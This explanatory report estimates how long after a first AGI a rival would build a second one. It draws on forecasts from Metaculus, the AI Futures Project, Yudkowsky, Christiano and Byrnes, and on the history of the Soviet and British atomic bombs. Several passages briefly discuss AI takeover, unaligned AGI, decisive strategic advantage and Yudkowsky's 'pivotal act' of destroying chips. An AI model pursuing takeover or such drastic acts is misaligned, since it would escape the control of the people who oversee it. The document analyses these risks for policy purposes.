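# How long a second AGI would take after the first

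## What would count as a second success

The replication gap is the time from the first training run that produces artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work, to the next separate run that does. The gap matters to governments and AI companies because it limits how long one developer could be the only one able to build AGI. That matters because the developer might use the time to build something much stronger, such as superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all mental work.

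Estimates depend on how AGI is defined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, puts AGI at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than the level of skilled people. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. To show how much wording can matter, it cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A low bar for AGI and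 a high bar for superintelligence leave more time between the two for a second AGI to arrive.

### What goes into a training run

A training run is the computation that produces a model. The developer starts with a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and feeds it data such as text. After each batch, an algorithm changes the weights slightly so that the network's outputs score better. Later phases often replace text with tasks that the model attempts and a program grades. The result is a file of weights, which the developer can store, run and copy. A full-scale run trains a model of the intended final size. Developers do many small experiments first, because these cost far less and help them choose the settings for the full-scale run.

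A training run needs a method, data, compute and staff. The method is the design of the network plus a long list of choices about how to train it, including fixes for things that go wrong. The data now include practice tasks as well as text and code. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer runs. The same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or support safety research, so a company short of compute for a big run can divert some from serving customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models" in an essay on AI leadership in 2028. Staff matter partly because nobody writes down all of a method, and engineers who change employers take some of it with them.

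An attempt is one full-scale run aimed at AGI. It succeeds if the resulting model meets the definition, even if the developer then judges the model too dangerous to use, because a rival would have to match its capability. An attempt fails if hardware faults or unstable training end the run early, or if the run finishes but the model is not good enough. A model that falls just short is still very valuable, because it may need only some further training.

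The line between the two outcomes will probably be blurry. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks, and they warn that the skills of real systems may be jagged, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Two developers' systems could therefore have different weaknesses as they near the line, and experts could pick different runs, months apart, as the first success.

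### Four things called "the second AGI"

Copies of the first AGI do not end the replication gap. Copying its weights takes no training run, and Genewein and colleagues count lossless replication among the advantages of digital systems because both the code and the accumulated memory copy perfectly. The first developer would thus have as many AGIs as its chips could run, more or less from the first day. A stolen copy would not end the gap either, although it would give the system a second holder. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues judge that US companies are far from secure against other states. They write that if those companies race to superhuman AI, China could get the same capabilities right after them.

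A repeat run by the same developer does produce a second AGI. It would show whether the first success was luck, and it would probably come soonest because the developer already has the method, the data and the chips. But there would still be only one developer able to build AGI. Any estimate of the replication gap therefore has to specify whether the second run is by the same developer or a rival. Most of the debate is about a rival.

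A rival's success can be an assisted replication or an independent one. In an assisted replication, the rival uses the first developer's weights, outputs or previously unpublished methods. It may get these through publication, staff moves, theft or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). In an independent replication, the rival uses none of these, but it can still draw on research that was already public and on the knowledge that AGI is possible.

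The route a second developer takes to AGI affects both how soon it arrives and whether it can overtake the leader. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists three ways for developers with little compute to get more out of it: improve their own algorithms and data faster than richer rivals do, replicate those rivals' innovations, or use the rivals' models, for example by training on their outputs. Only a developer that improves its own methods has a chance of overtaking the frontier. Copying mainly helps a developer catch up, so one that relies on its rivals' work may well reach AGI sooner but then stay behind.

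Real cases will mix independent and assisted success. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides the capabilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes distillation, espionage, smuggled chips and purchased practice environments. Smuggled chips would speed up a second success without making it an assisted one, because they contain no information about how the first developer did it.

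### Near-equal or far stronger

The importance of the replication gap depends largely on how it compares with the time from the first AGI to superintelligence. Suppose a rival builds AGI 12 months after the first developer. If superintelligence arrives 30 months after the first AGI, the rival has 18 months to compete against a roughly similar system. If it arrives after six months, the rival's new AGI has to compete against a superintelligence that has already existed for six months.

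Published figures are consistent with either kind of outcome. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how long superintelligence would take to follow weak AGI. In late 2025, the estimate from 332 forecasters was 32.6 months. Gan's model uses 18 months for a similar stretch, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates in the model because better AI speeds up AI research, so the leader needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and only three for the second. A rival that arrives in month 15 finds the leader halfway up the scale, but three months later the leader is at the top. A short delay can therefore set a rival back very little or a great deal, depending on when it falls.

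Having an equally good model would not make the second developer an equal rival either. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in hardware, AI use and the quality of the technology, because feedback between these can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real US advantage over China is having about nine times the compute, not a few months' lead in research. With identical models and that ratio of chips, the US could run about nine instances for every one in China.

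The most extreme worry is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. His claim applies to an equally long lead in AGI only if the leader gets from AGI to superintelligence in time.

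Another interval is the time between the creation of the first AGI and the public learning of it. Companies can use a model internally before they release it, which is why the pause that Lifland and colleagues propose would cover internal models too. Another of their proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. They expect that companies would then often release models to the public before their own researchers could use them to build the next ones.

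Secrecy can distort the apparent gap. If one company succeeds in January but doesn't announce it until July, and another succeeds in August and announces it immediately, the public sees a gap of one month when the true gap is seven. Until July, the second company may also believe that it is ahead.

### The stages of the gap

For a rival that starts from behind, the gap has five parts: the time to learn of the first success, work out the method, obtain the chips, go through failed runs, and complete a successful run. The table adds up these times for two illustrative cases. The numbers are invented and are not forecasts.

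| Stage | Illustration A: the rival must find the method (months) | Illustration B: the method has leaked (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the first success | 1 | 0 |
| Working out the method | 4 | 1 |
| Obtaining the chips | 0 | 0 |
| Failed runs | 2 runs × 3 = 6 | 0 |
| The successful run | 3 | 3 |
| **Replication gap** | **14** | **4** |

In illustration A, the failed runs take more time than any other stage, and each further failure would add three months, so the likelihood that a large run fails matters a good deal. In illustration B, almost nothing is left except the run itself, which a leak cannot shorten much unless the weights leak.

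Both cases assume that the rival already has enough chips. If it does not, getting them could take longer than the other stages, though the number required falls as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year, and they cite a newer estimate of sixfold. With better algorithms alone, a rival with one ninth of the chips that the first success required would have enough after two years at the threefold rate, or about 15 months at the sixfold rate. Adding chips would shorten the wait further, but the rival would also need access to the improved algorithms, and a leader with an AGI would have good reason to stop publishing them.

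Adding up the stages also assumes that each begins when the previous one ends, but stages can overlap. A rival that needs six months to obtain chips and four to work out the method can do both at once and take six months instead of ten. With enough chips, it could do the two failed runs of illustration A side by side, which would cut the total from 14 months to 11, although it would start the second run without the lessons of the first. A rival already partway through a run that will succeed on the day of the first success would skip most of the stages in the table. The gap would be the time left in that run, perhaps a few weeks, whether or not the rival had heard the news.

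### Calendar lag and catch-up time

The most common published measure of who is ahead is the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has today. Like most such figures, it does not measure the replication gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculates the lag for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It counts the time between an open-weight model's release and the earliest date on which any proprietary model had scored at least as high. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of hard benchmarks, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best proprietary model at that time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag does not show how long the follower will take to gain the remaining nine points.

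Catch-up time is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped advancing. It can be much longer than the lag, because a follower that learns from the leader has less to learn as it gets closer. Suppose the follower is six points behind and gains one point a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from the leader's work. If the leader has also been gaining one point a month, the calendar lag is six months. If the leader then stops, the follower's gains from the leader's work shrink in proportion to the gap. They fall to 0.4 points a month when half the gap has closed and almost to zero near the end, leaving only the 0.2 from its own research. The first three points take about four months and the last three about eight, so the catch-up time is about twelve months.

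Those totals match the ones Gan uses, a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. Gan took both figures from Lifland and colleagues, who judged the American lead over China to be four to eight months and the catch-up time to be about a year, so the two works count as one piece of evidence. In Gan's main calibration, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader at the outset. That share is the value required to fit the model to those judgements, and nobody has measured it directly.

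On the day a follower gets its own AGI, its calendar lag is by definition the replication gap. Today's lag is therefore a forecast of the gap if the follower stays equally far behind until then. If the leader instead stopped as soon as it succeeded, the gap would equal the catch-up time. On Gan's numbers, a second AGI would come six months after the first if the leader kept going and the follower kept pace, and twelve months after if the leader stopped. The leader's halt would delay the follower because the follower is assumed to borrow so much from the leader.

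No study measures the replication gap directly. As of December 2026 there is no agreed first AGI, and so no date to count from. Sarma and colleagues add that AGI forecasting still lacks resolved forecasts, so forecasters have no track record to check. Every figure for the gap is therefore an inference, and the most direct ones come from people who have stated a number outright.

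## Estimates that forecasters and researchers have given

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted in 2022 that two years after the leading developer became able to build an AI that could destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He also used a shorter interval, six months, for a rival to overtake a leader that had chosen to build only a weak, safe system.

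His reasons were that suitable chips are all over the world and that researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Developers can therefore build the same thing with a smaller and smaller share of the world's compute. If every powerful developer held back, a weaker one would still build it later, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

The two figures are fairly consistent. If five rivals arrived at even intervals over 24 months, the first would come after about five months. But Yudkowsky derived neither number, and elsewhere in the same argument he allowed a year or even three. Both are round numbers, and his argument would hold with any of these figures. He concluded that the leader has only a limited time to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His example was destroying the world's AI chips, which he chose to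 convey the scale of the task and did not advocate. An AI too weak for such an act would not help, because a rival would build the dangerous one some months later.

His threshold also differs from AGI. An AI that matches skilled people at mental work might be unable to destroy the world, so his two years could start later than the replication gap does.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, published a reply the same year. He agreed with much of what Yudkowsky wrote about the danger, but he expected AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, and to get better at this gradually. He saw no crucial threshold at which an AI becomes smart enough to improve itself. On this view, weaker systems would speed up research, including safety research, before any system could overpower humanity. Christiano therefore thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. He also thought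 a small group was unlikely to suddenly pull far ahead of a large industry.

If Christiano is right, a rival six months behind the leader has a somewhat worse AI, and how much those six months matter depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. Gradual progress can still be quick. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months.

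### Being able to build AGI and building it

Yudkowsky counted developers that could build a dangerous AI, but the replication gap ends only when one of them completes a successful run. Asya Bergal, then at the research group AI Impacts, had discussed this difference in 2020. She described a world in which very many people could build dangerous AGI before anyone could build a safe one. That could happen only if many people who were able to build dangerous AGI chose not to.

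Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, expected someone to build AGI when only a few actors were able to. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested how that number might be much larger. In his example, if each capable actor had a 1 percent chance of building unaligned AGI (AGI whose goals conflict with those of its makers), about 100 actors could be capable before one built it.

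Shah's figure is an average. If each actor independently has probability *p* of going ahead, it takes an average of 1/*p* actors to reach the first that does. That is 100 actors when *p* is 1 percent, although there is an even chance that one goes ahead by the 69th. When *p* is 20 percent, the average is five. For Yudkowsky's leader and five rivals, the chance that at least one of the six goes ahead is about 6 percent if *p* is 1 percent and about 74 percent if *p* is 20 percent.

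Kokotajlo's expectation looks better for AGI in general, whether or not it is aligned. Several large companies openly aim to build AGI, so the chance that a capable company will try is far above 1 percent. The first success would probably raise that chance further by showing that AGI is possible. Governments could still lengthen the gap if the first AGI frightened them into blocking a second, but a technical estimate such as Yudkowsky's does not include political delays.

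### If AGI needs a new algorithm

Most estimates assume that AGI will come from scaling up and refining the methods that companies use now. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, argued in 2025 that it will come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He thinks such an algorithm could go from unimpressive to superintelligent in zero to two years.

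Byrnes argues that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout, simple enough for the small human genome to specify. People invented farming, science and computers with that same algorithm, unmodified. An AI with a similar algorithm could learn a new job for itself, so its developer would not have to gather data or build practice tasks for every skill. Turning a first working version into a very powerful one would then take very little engineering. Byrnes also guesses that human-level AGI would need only about as much hardware as a single gaming graphics card, even for training.

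If Byrnes is right, a second team could replicate AGI easily but would have little time to do it. Chips would be no obstacle, and a team that learned the algorithm could start almost at once. But his range of zero to two years begins while the system still looks unimpressive, so the time from AGI to superintelligence is only the last part of it, and at the low end there would be no time at all. If the whole period lasted 12 months and the system reached AGI in month nine, a rival would have three months to notice, learn the algorithm and finish its own run before the leader had a superintelligence.

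Critics replied that someone would probably have found a much more powerful approach by now if one existed, since neuroscience is an old field and the profits would be enormous. Byrnes concedes that such valuable technologies rarely appear years later than they could have, with a few exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin. Another answer is that few people have long been able to afford the search. A training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would have cost far more a decade earlier.

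A more serious objection to Byrnes's estimate of the gap is that the brain's algorithm may have many parts. Versions with only some of the parts would then work to some degree, and rivals would see them improve and have time to copy them. Byrnes's range therefore applies only if someone discovers nearly the whole algorithm at once.

### The Metaculus medians

Metaculus forecasters answering the question from casens have estimated how long a rival might have before superintelligence, though not the replication gap itself. The question measures this time from weak AGI, which Metaculus defines as a single system that can pass a list of tests. These include a school mathematics exam, an old Atari game and a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person. Passing them is much easier than matching skilled people at nearly all mental work.

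| Date | Forecasters | Lower quartile (months) | Median (months) | Upper quartile (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 12.1 | 42.2 | 141.6 |
| July 2025 | 320 | 8.2 | 29.9 | 120 |
| October 2025 | 332 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 135 |

The median fell by more than 12 months within a year and then rose by three months. The spread of the forecast is much wider than these changes. In October 2025, the combined forecast gave a 25 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within about nine and a half months, and the same chance that it would take more than 11 years. In July, casens had drawn a combined forecast with a 12 percent chance of more than 50 years and about a 1 percent chance of less than a day.

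Based on the October numbers, a rival six months behind the leader would have a better than 75 percent chance of reaching weak AGI before superintelligence arrived. The chance would be lower for full AGI, because the leader would have spent some of the 32.8 months getting there from weak AGI.

The site's other medians suggest that this could take most or all of that time. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had a median answer of 17 October 2027 from about 1,700 forecasters as of late October 2025. Adding 32.8 months gives July 2030 for superintelligence. The median for the first general AI system, which has to meet a stricter standard, was June 2033, nearly three years later. Medians from different groups need not add up, and only 332 people answered the question about superintelligence, against about 1,800 for the one about general AI. But combining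 these medians puts superintelligence before AGI, so they cannot serve as one consistent forecast.

Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Metaculus has another question about a superintelligent oracle, a system that only has to answer questions. In October 2025, its median from 240 forecasters was 22.4 months, about ten months shorter than the median for the casens question. All these estimates are more than a year old, and some prominent forecasters have since shortened their own considerably.

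A smaller group has forecast how long the first AGI would stay hidden. Metaculus' *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours* (2021) asks for the number of hours between the system coming online and the public learning of it, as historians will judge it 50 years later. In March 2025 the median from 63 forecasters was about 1,130 hours (47 days), with quartiles of 219 hours (about nine days) and 4,905 hours (nearly seven months). The combined forecast gave a 16 percent chance of more than 10,000 hours (about 14 months).

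At the median estimate, secrecy would add about a month and a half to the gap if the rival did nothing until it heard the news, but nothing if the rival was already training its own candidate. At the upper quartile, the period of secrecy would be about as long as the entire lag that many people now attribute to China.

### The AI Futures Project on China

Gan's model uses two figures from the AI Futures Project, a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. Both are for China, the rival mentioned most in American policy debates.

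The AI Futures Project had earlier put China three to six months behind. Its *Why America Wins* explains why the lead would be so short when America has five times the compute. Each country's chips are split among AI companies and other users, and the quality of a model depends on how much compute a single developer can concentrate. Google, which probably has the most of any American company, has only about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, while OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If the United States had 70 percent, China would have 14 percent, and a single national effort that used all of it would have nearly as much as Google. The AI Futures Project therefore thought that China could catch up, or even take the lead, if it pooled its chips better than America did.

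Lifland and colleagues point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The most important thing to estimate, according to tilmanr and Schaeffer, is the gap that would remain during such a slowdown, and they consider the present lag a poor guide to it.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave an estimate close to the project's. At a Harvard forum in October 2026, he put the American lead at about six months (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). Sullivan and the project may well be drawing on the same public comparisons of models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives only a loose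 upper limit. He believes that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long.

All of these figures are for China. The second AGI could just as well come from another American company, which can hire the leader's engineers and legally buy the same chips. The figures are therefore more like an upper bound on the replication gap than a central estimate, as long as China keeps pace.

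Theft could also help China reach AGI sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, Chinese attempts to steal the training recipe would probably succeed, and attempts to steal the weights might too.

### What the November 2026 forecast implies for a follower

The same update, dated 10 November 2026, is mainly about how soon very capable AI will arrive, and it uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. AGI, if it means AI that matches skilled people, would come before a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is narrower than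 AGI but requires greater ability within its field.

All the forecasters now expect the researcher milestone to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that the expert milestone will follow before 2028. Their largest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

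They then tried several ways of projecting it forward:

- A straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste, meaning the skill of choosing good experiments, gives the researcher milestone in July or September 2027.
- Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- The group's main model, restricted to simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027, and somewhat later if they must also match a slower pace in May 2026.

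In a simple model by Tom Davidson, an AI forecasting researcher, superintelligence arrives in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone.

If these dates are right, a follower only a few months behind could have much less capable AI than the leader. Suppose the leader reaches the researcher milestone in July 2027 and the expert milestone in December. A follower six months behind gets its automated researchers in January 2028, when the leader already has an AI that outperforms the top experts in virtually every field.

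Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of the researcher milestone in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He agrees that such a system would lead quickly to one that could do all white-collar work. He thus disagrees with the project mostly about when this rapid progress begins, but a follower's chances depend more on how long it lasts.

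### How far the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed a great deal in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. The Automated Coder is an earlier and easier milestone, at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident. At that time, even the fastest version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, but less than three months later the group concluded that AI had reached that speedup.

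The group had earlier erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid progress, included predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In the scenario, progress from full coding automation to superintelligence takes place during 2027. At 65 percent of that speed, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or around 18 months. A change of that size would determine whether a developer a year behind the leader reached AGI before or after superintelligence arrived.

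The group deserves credit for publishing such checks, and few other AGI forecasters have done as much. But the checks cover the pace of progress, and skill at forecasting that pace may not carry over to forecasting how long a second AGI would take after the first.

There are also fewer independent opinions here than estimates. Kokotajlo took part in the 2020 exchange with Bergal and co-wrote *AI 2027* and the 2026 updates. Apart from the AI Futures Project's figures, the estimates come from a handful of individuals and a few hundred Metaculus users. They were forecasting different events, so averaging their estimates would not give a meaningful result. Yudkowsky's two years start from an AI that could destroy the world, Byrnes's from an algorithm that still looks unimpressive, and the Metaculus medians from a system that passes a list of tests.

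## How long second successes took in earlier technologies

Nobody can yet check a forecast of when the second AGI will arrive, but the date of the second success is known for many earlier technologies. The atomic bomb is the best-documented case. The United States tested the first one on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. American officials spent much of that time trying to forecast the Soviet test, so the case also shows how accurately well-informed people estimated such a gap.

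### Nuclear weapons and missiles

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord lists when the first five nuclear powers acquired three technologies. He based the list on a longer table of technology races in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China | First to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
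| Atomic (fission) bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | 1952 | 1953 or 1955 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 | 1 or 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 | 1 year |

The hydrogen bomb has two Soviet dates because the 1953 device used fusion but got most of its energy from fission. Britain bought its 1968 missiles from the United States.

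The gap was much shorter for the later technologies. By 1952 the Soviet Union had nuclear reactors, laboratories and trained staff, most of which it had lacked in 1945. AI companies that trail the leader today look more like the Soviet Union in 1952 than in 1945, since they already have large computing clusters and train their models in similar ways. Followers can also overtake one another. China tested its first atomic bomb four years after France did, but its first hydrogen bomb a year before.

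The United States tested the first hydrogen bomb three years after the Soviet Union became the second country to build an atomic bomb, a far weaker weapon. If AI followed the same order, the second AGI would come well before superintelligence. But AI might not follow it, because an AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, could help build its successor.

The four-year gap was about as long as the original American project, which took three and a half years. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points out that no country has since built its first bomb faster. The Soviet Union had a small programme from 1943, with about 20 scientists, but made the bomb a top priority only in August 1945 and then took slightly longer than the Americans had.

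The Soviet Union needed that long even with a lot of help. Its spies inside the British and American programmes supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages, and Ord reports a common estimate that this saved one to two years. Without the espionage, the gap might have been five or six years. The Soviet Union also recruited German scientists and seized German uranium, which brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year.

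Britain had help from its wartime work with the United States. It sent scientists to every Manhattan Project facility, according to *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history by the US Department of Energy. Congress ended the cooperation in 1946, and the United States then denied British scientists still working there access to papers they had written days before. The British government formally decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, nearly six years later.

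The Soviet Union and Britain both had help copying the American atomic bomb, so neither date shows how long an independent replication would have taken. Britain finished three years after the Soviet Union even though British scientists had helped build the American bomb, so access to the method cannot have been the main constraint. The Soviet Union put far more of its economy into the work.

### American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

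General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, raised his estimates of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb during the autumn of 1945. In September he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need up to ten years. In October he told a House committee that another great power would need five to 20 years. In November he told a Senate committee that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter", if they worked in complete secrecy.

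Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, doubted that Soviet industry could build the plants needed for an atomic bomb. *(W)Archives* (Houghton, 2014) describes how he consulted the companies that had built the American plants. A DuPont official told him that the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford. The company's president thought it would take them at least four or five years if they already had the basic plans. A vice-president of Union Carbide thought that another kind of plant would take at least ten years without American knowledge. In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviet Union would need a decade or more even if it had received complete blueprints at the end of the war.

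Many physicists gave shorter estimates, partly because they had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and respected them.

| Date | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | About 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates, later part of the CIA | 1950 to 1953 |
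| December 1947 | The same office | Probably not before 1953 |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| August 1949 | CIA | The same |
| **29 August 1949** | | **Actual test** |

The official US forecast of the first Soviet atomic test became less accurate over time. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) shows that analysts began with a simple range of 1950 to 1953, then increasingly favored the later years. The CIA memorandum *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948) called mid-1950 only "remotely possible". Its most probable date was five years away, but the test came 14 months later. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949) still gave mid-1950 as the earliest date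 as of 1 July 1949. The CIA repeated its forecast on 24 August, five days before the test.

The analysts gave too much weight to the scarcity of one input, uranium. Prewar geological surveys had found little rich uranium ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the known supply elsewhere. From 1946 Western governments also restricted exports of uranium-processing equipment. The analysts assumed that the restrictions were working, so they predicted even later dates.

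Intelligence analysts had evidence that the Soviet atomic programme was larger than they estimated. In early 1947 a source inside a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The entire American output was three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium was making uranium metal, and the analysts calculated that it was enough to make up to 60 tons a month. They decided that the Soviet programme could not be that large because the known ore reserves would not sustain it. But Soviet miners were already working poorer deposits in the Urals, which Western surveys had missed.

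Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer and less accurate estimates. Groves was right about the obstacles, since the shortage of uranium and the ruined economy slowed the Soviet programme more than the physics did. But he did not foresee how much Stalin would make the country sacrifice to overcome them, and he seems not to have considered espionage. The physicists' estimates were closer partly by luck, because they were thinking mainly about the physics.

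According to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), only the Air Force correctly predicted the date. This may not reflect better analysis. The Air Force was the main service for delivering nuclear weapons, so an early Soviet bomb would make it more important, and Gordin thinks this shaped its forecast. The Navy had the opposite interest and predicted a later date. AI companies and their critics have similar interests in how large a lead looks.

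Forecasters of the Soviet atomic bomb agreed less than they seemed to. In 1945 many predicted it would take five years, and in 1948 they were still predicting five years, which moved the expected date from 1950 to 1953. Some meant the time to a first test, while others meant the time to a working reactor or a stockpile. Estimates of when a second AGI would arrive have the same weaknesses.

### The policies behind and after the estimates

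Decisions about diplomacy, troop deployments and demobilisation all depended on how long the American monopoly would last. Time reported from the Senate hearings that Groves wanted the United States to keep making bombs under full government control until there was a workable international policy. He thought such a policy would require inspectors who could go everywhere in the world. A 20-year monopoly would have left plenty of time to negotiate this, but the actual monopoly lasted only four years.

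The long estimates also supported the attempt to deny the Soviet Union uranium and equipment. This policy slowed the Soviet programme, but much less than the analysts assumed. Because they had based their late dates partly on the policy's success, they were less inclined to believe evidence that it was failing.

Watching for the Soviet test was a more useful policy than relying on a forecast of it. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for a system to detect foreign explosions because he feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor". Burr writes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that an interim network was running routinely by the spring of 1949. President Truman was able to announce the Soviet explosion on 23 September, less than a month after it happened.

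### Knowing that it can be done

Ord thinks one of the Manhattan Project's most important secrets was simply that an atomic bomb was feasible. Before 1945, governments did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, or even roughly how much it would cost. A government that spent too little would lose its money and get no weapon, so many hesitated to commit.

News of a first success could persuade other governments to try. Suppose a bomb is worth three times its cost to a government. The project is then a good bet only if its chance of success is above one in three, so a government that puts the chance at one in five stays out. After Hiroshima, it knows that a bomb can work, and the project becomes attractive even though nothing about the method has leaked. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, when its spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again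 immediately after Hiroshima.

Feasibility is also hard to hide. In 1940 Soviet physicists inferred that the United States must be working on a bomb because well-known names had vanished from scientific journals. In 1945 the American government published a report on the project to establish what scientists could and could not discuss. The first edition included a sentence about a reactor problem that the government had intended to keep secret, and the second edition omitted it. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the missing sentence that the problem was important.

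News of a first success would probably have a smaller effect with AGI, because the largest AI companies are already trying to build it. The news could matter more to governments that have not yet tried, or to a company that had chosen the wrong method.

### Knowing how to do it

Proof that a technology works does not give others the skill to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb-making depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If all of a country's experienced designers died without training successors, the country would have to go through something like the original invention again.

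In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it but still took longer than the Americans had. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, attribute this partly to skills the documents could not convey. Britain tried to copy the same bomb with several people who had worked on it, but ran into many practical problems and ended up with a significantly different design.

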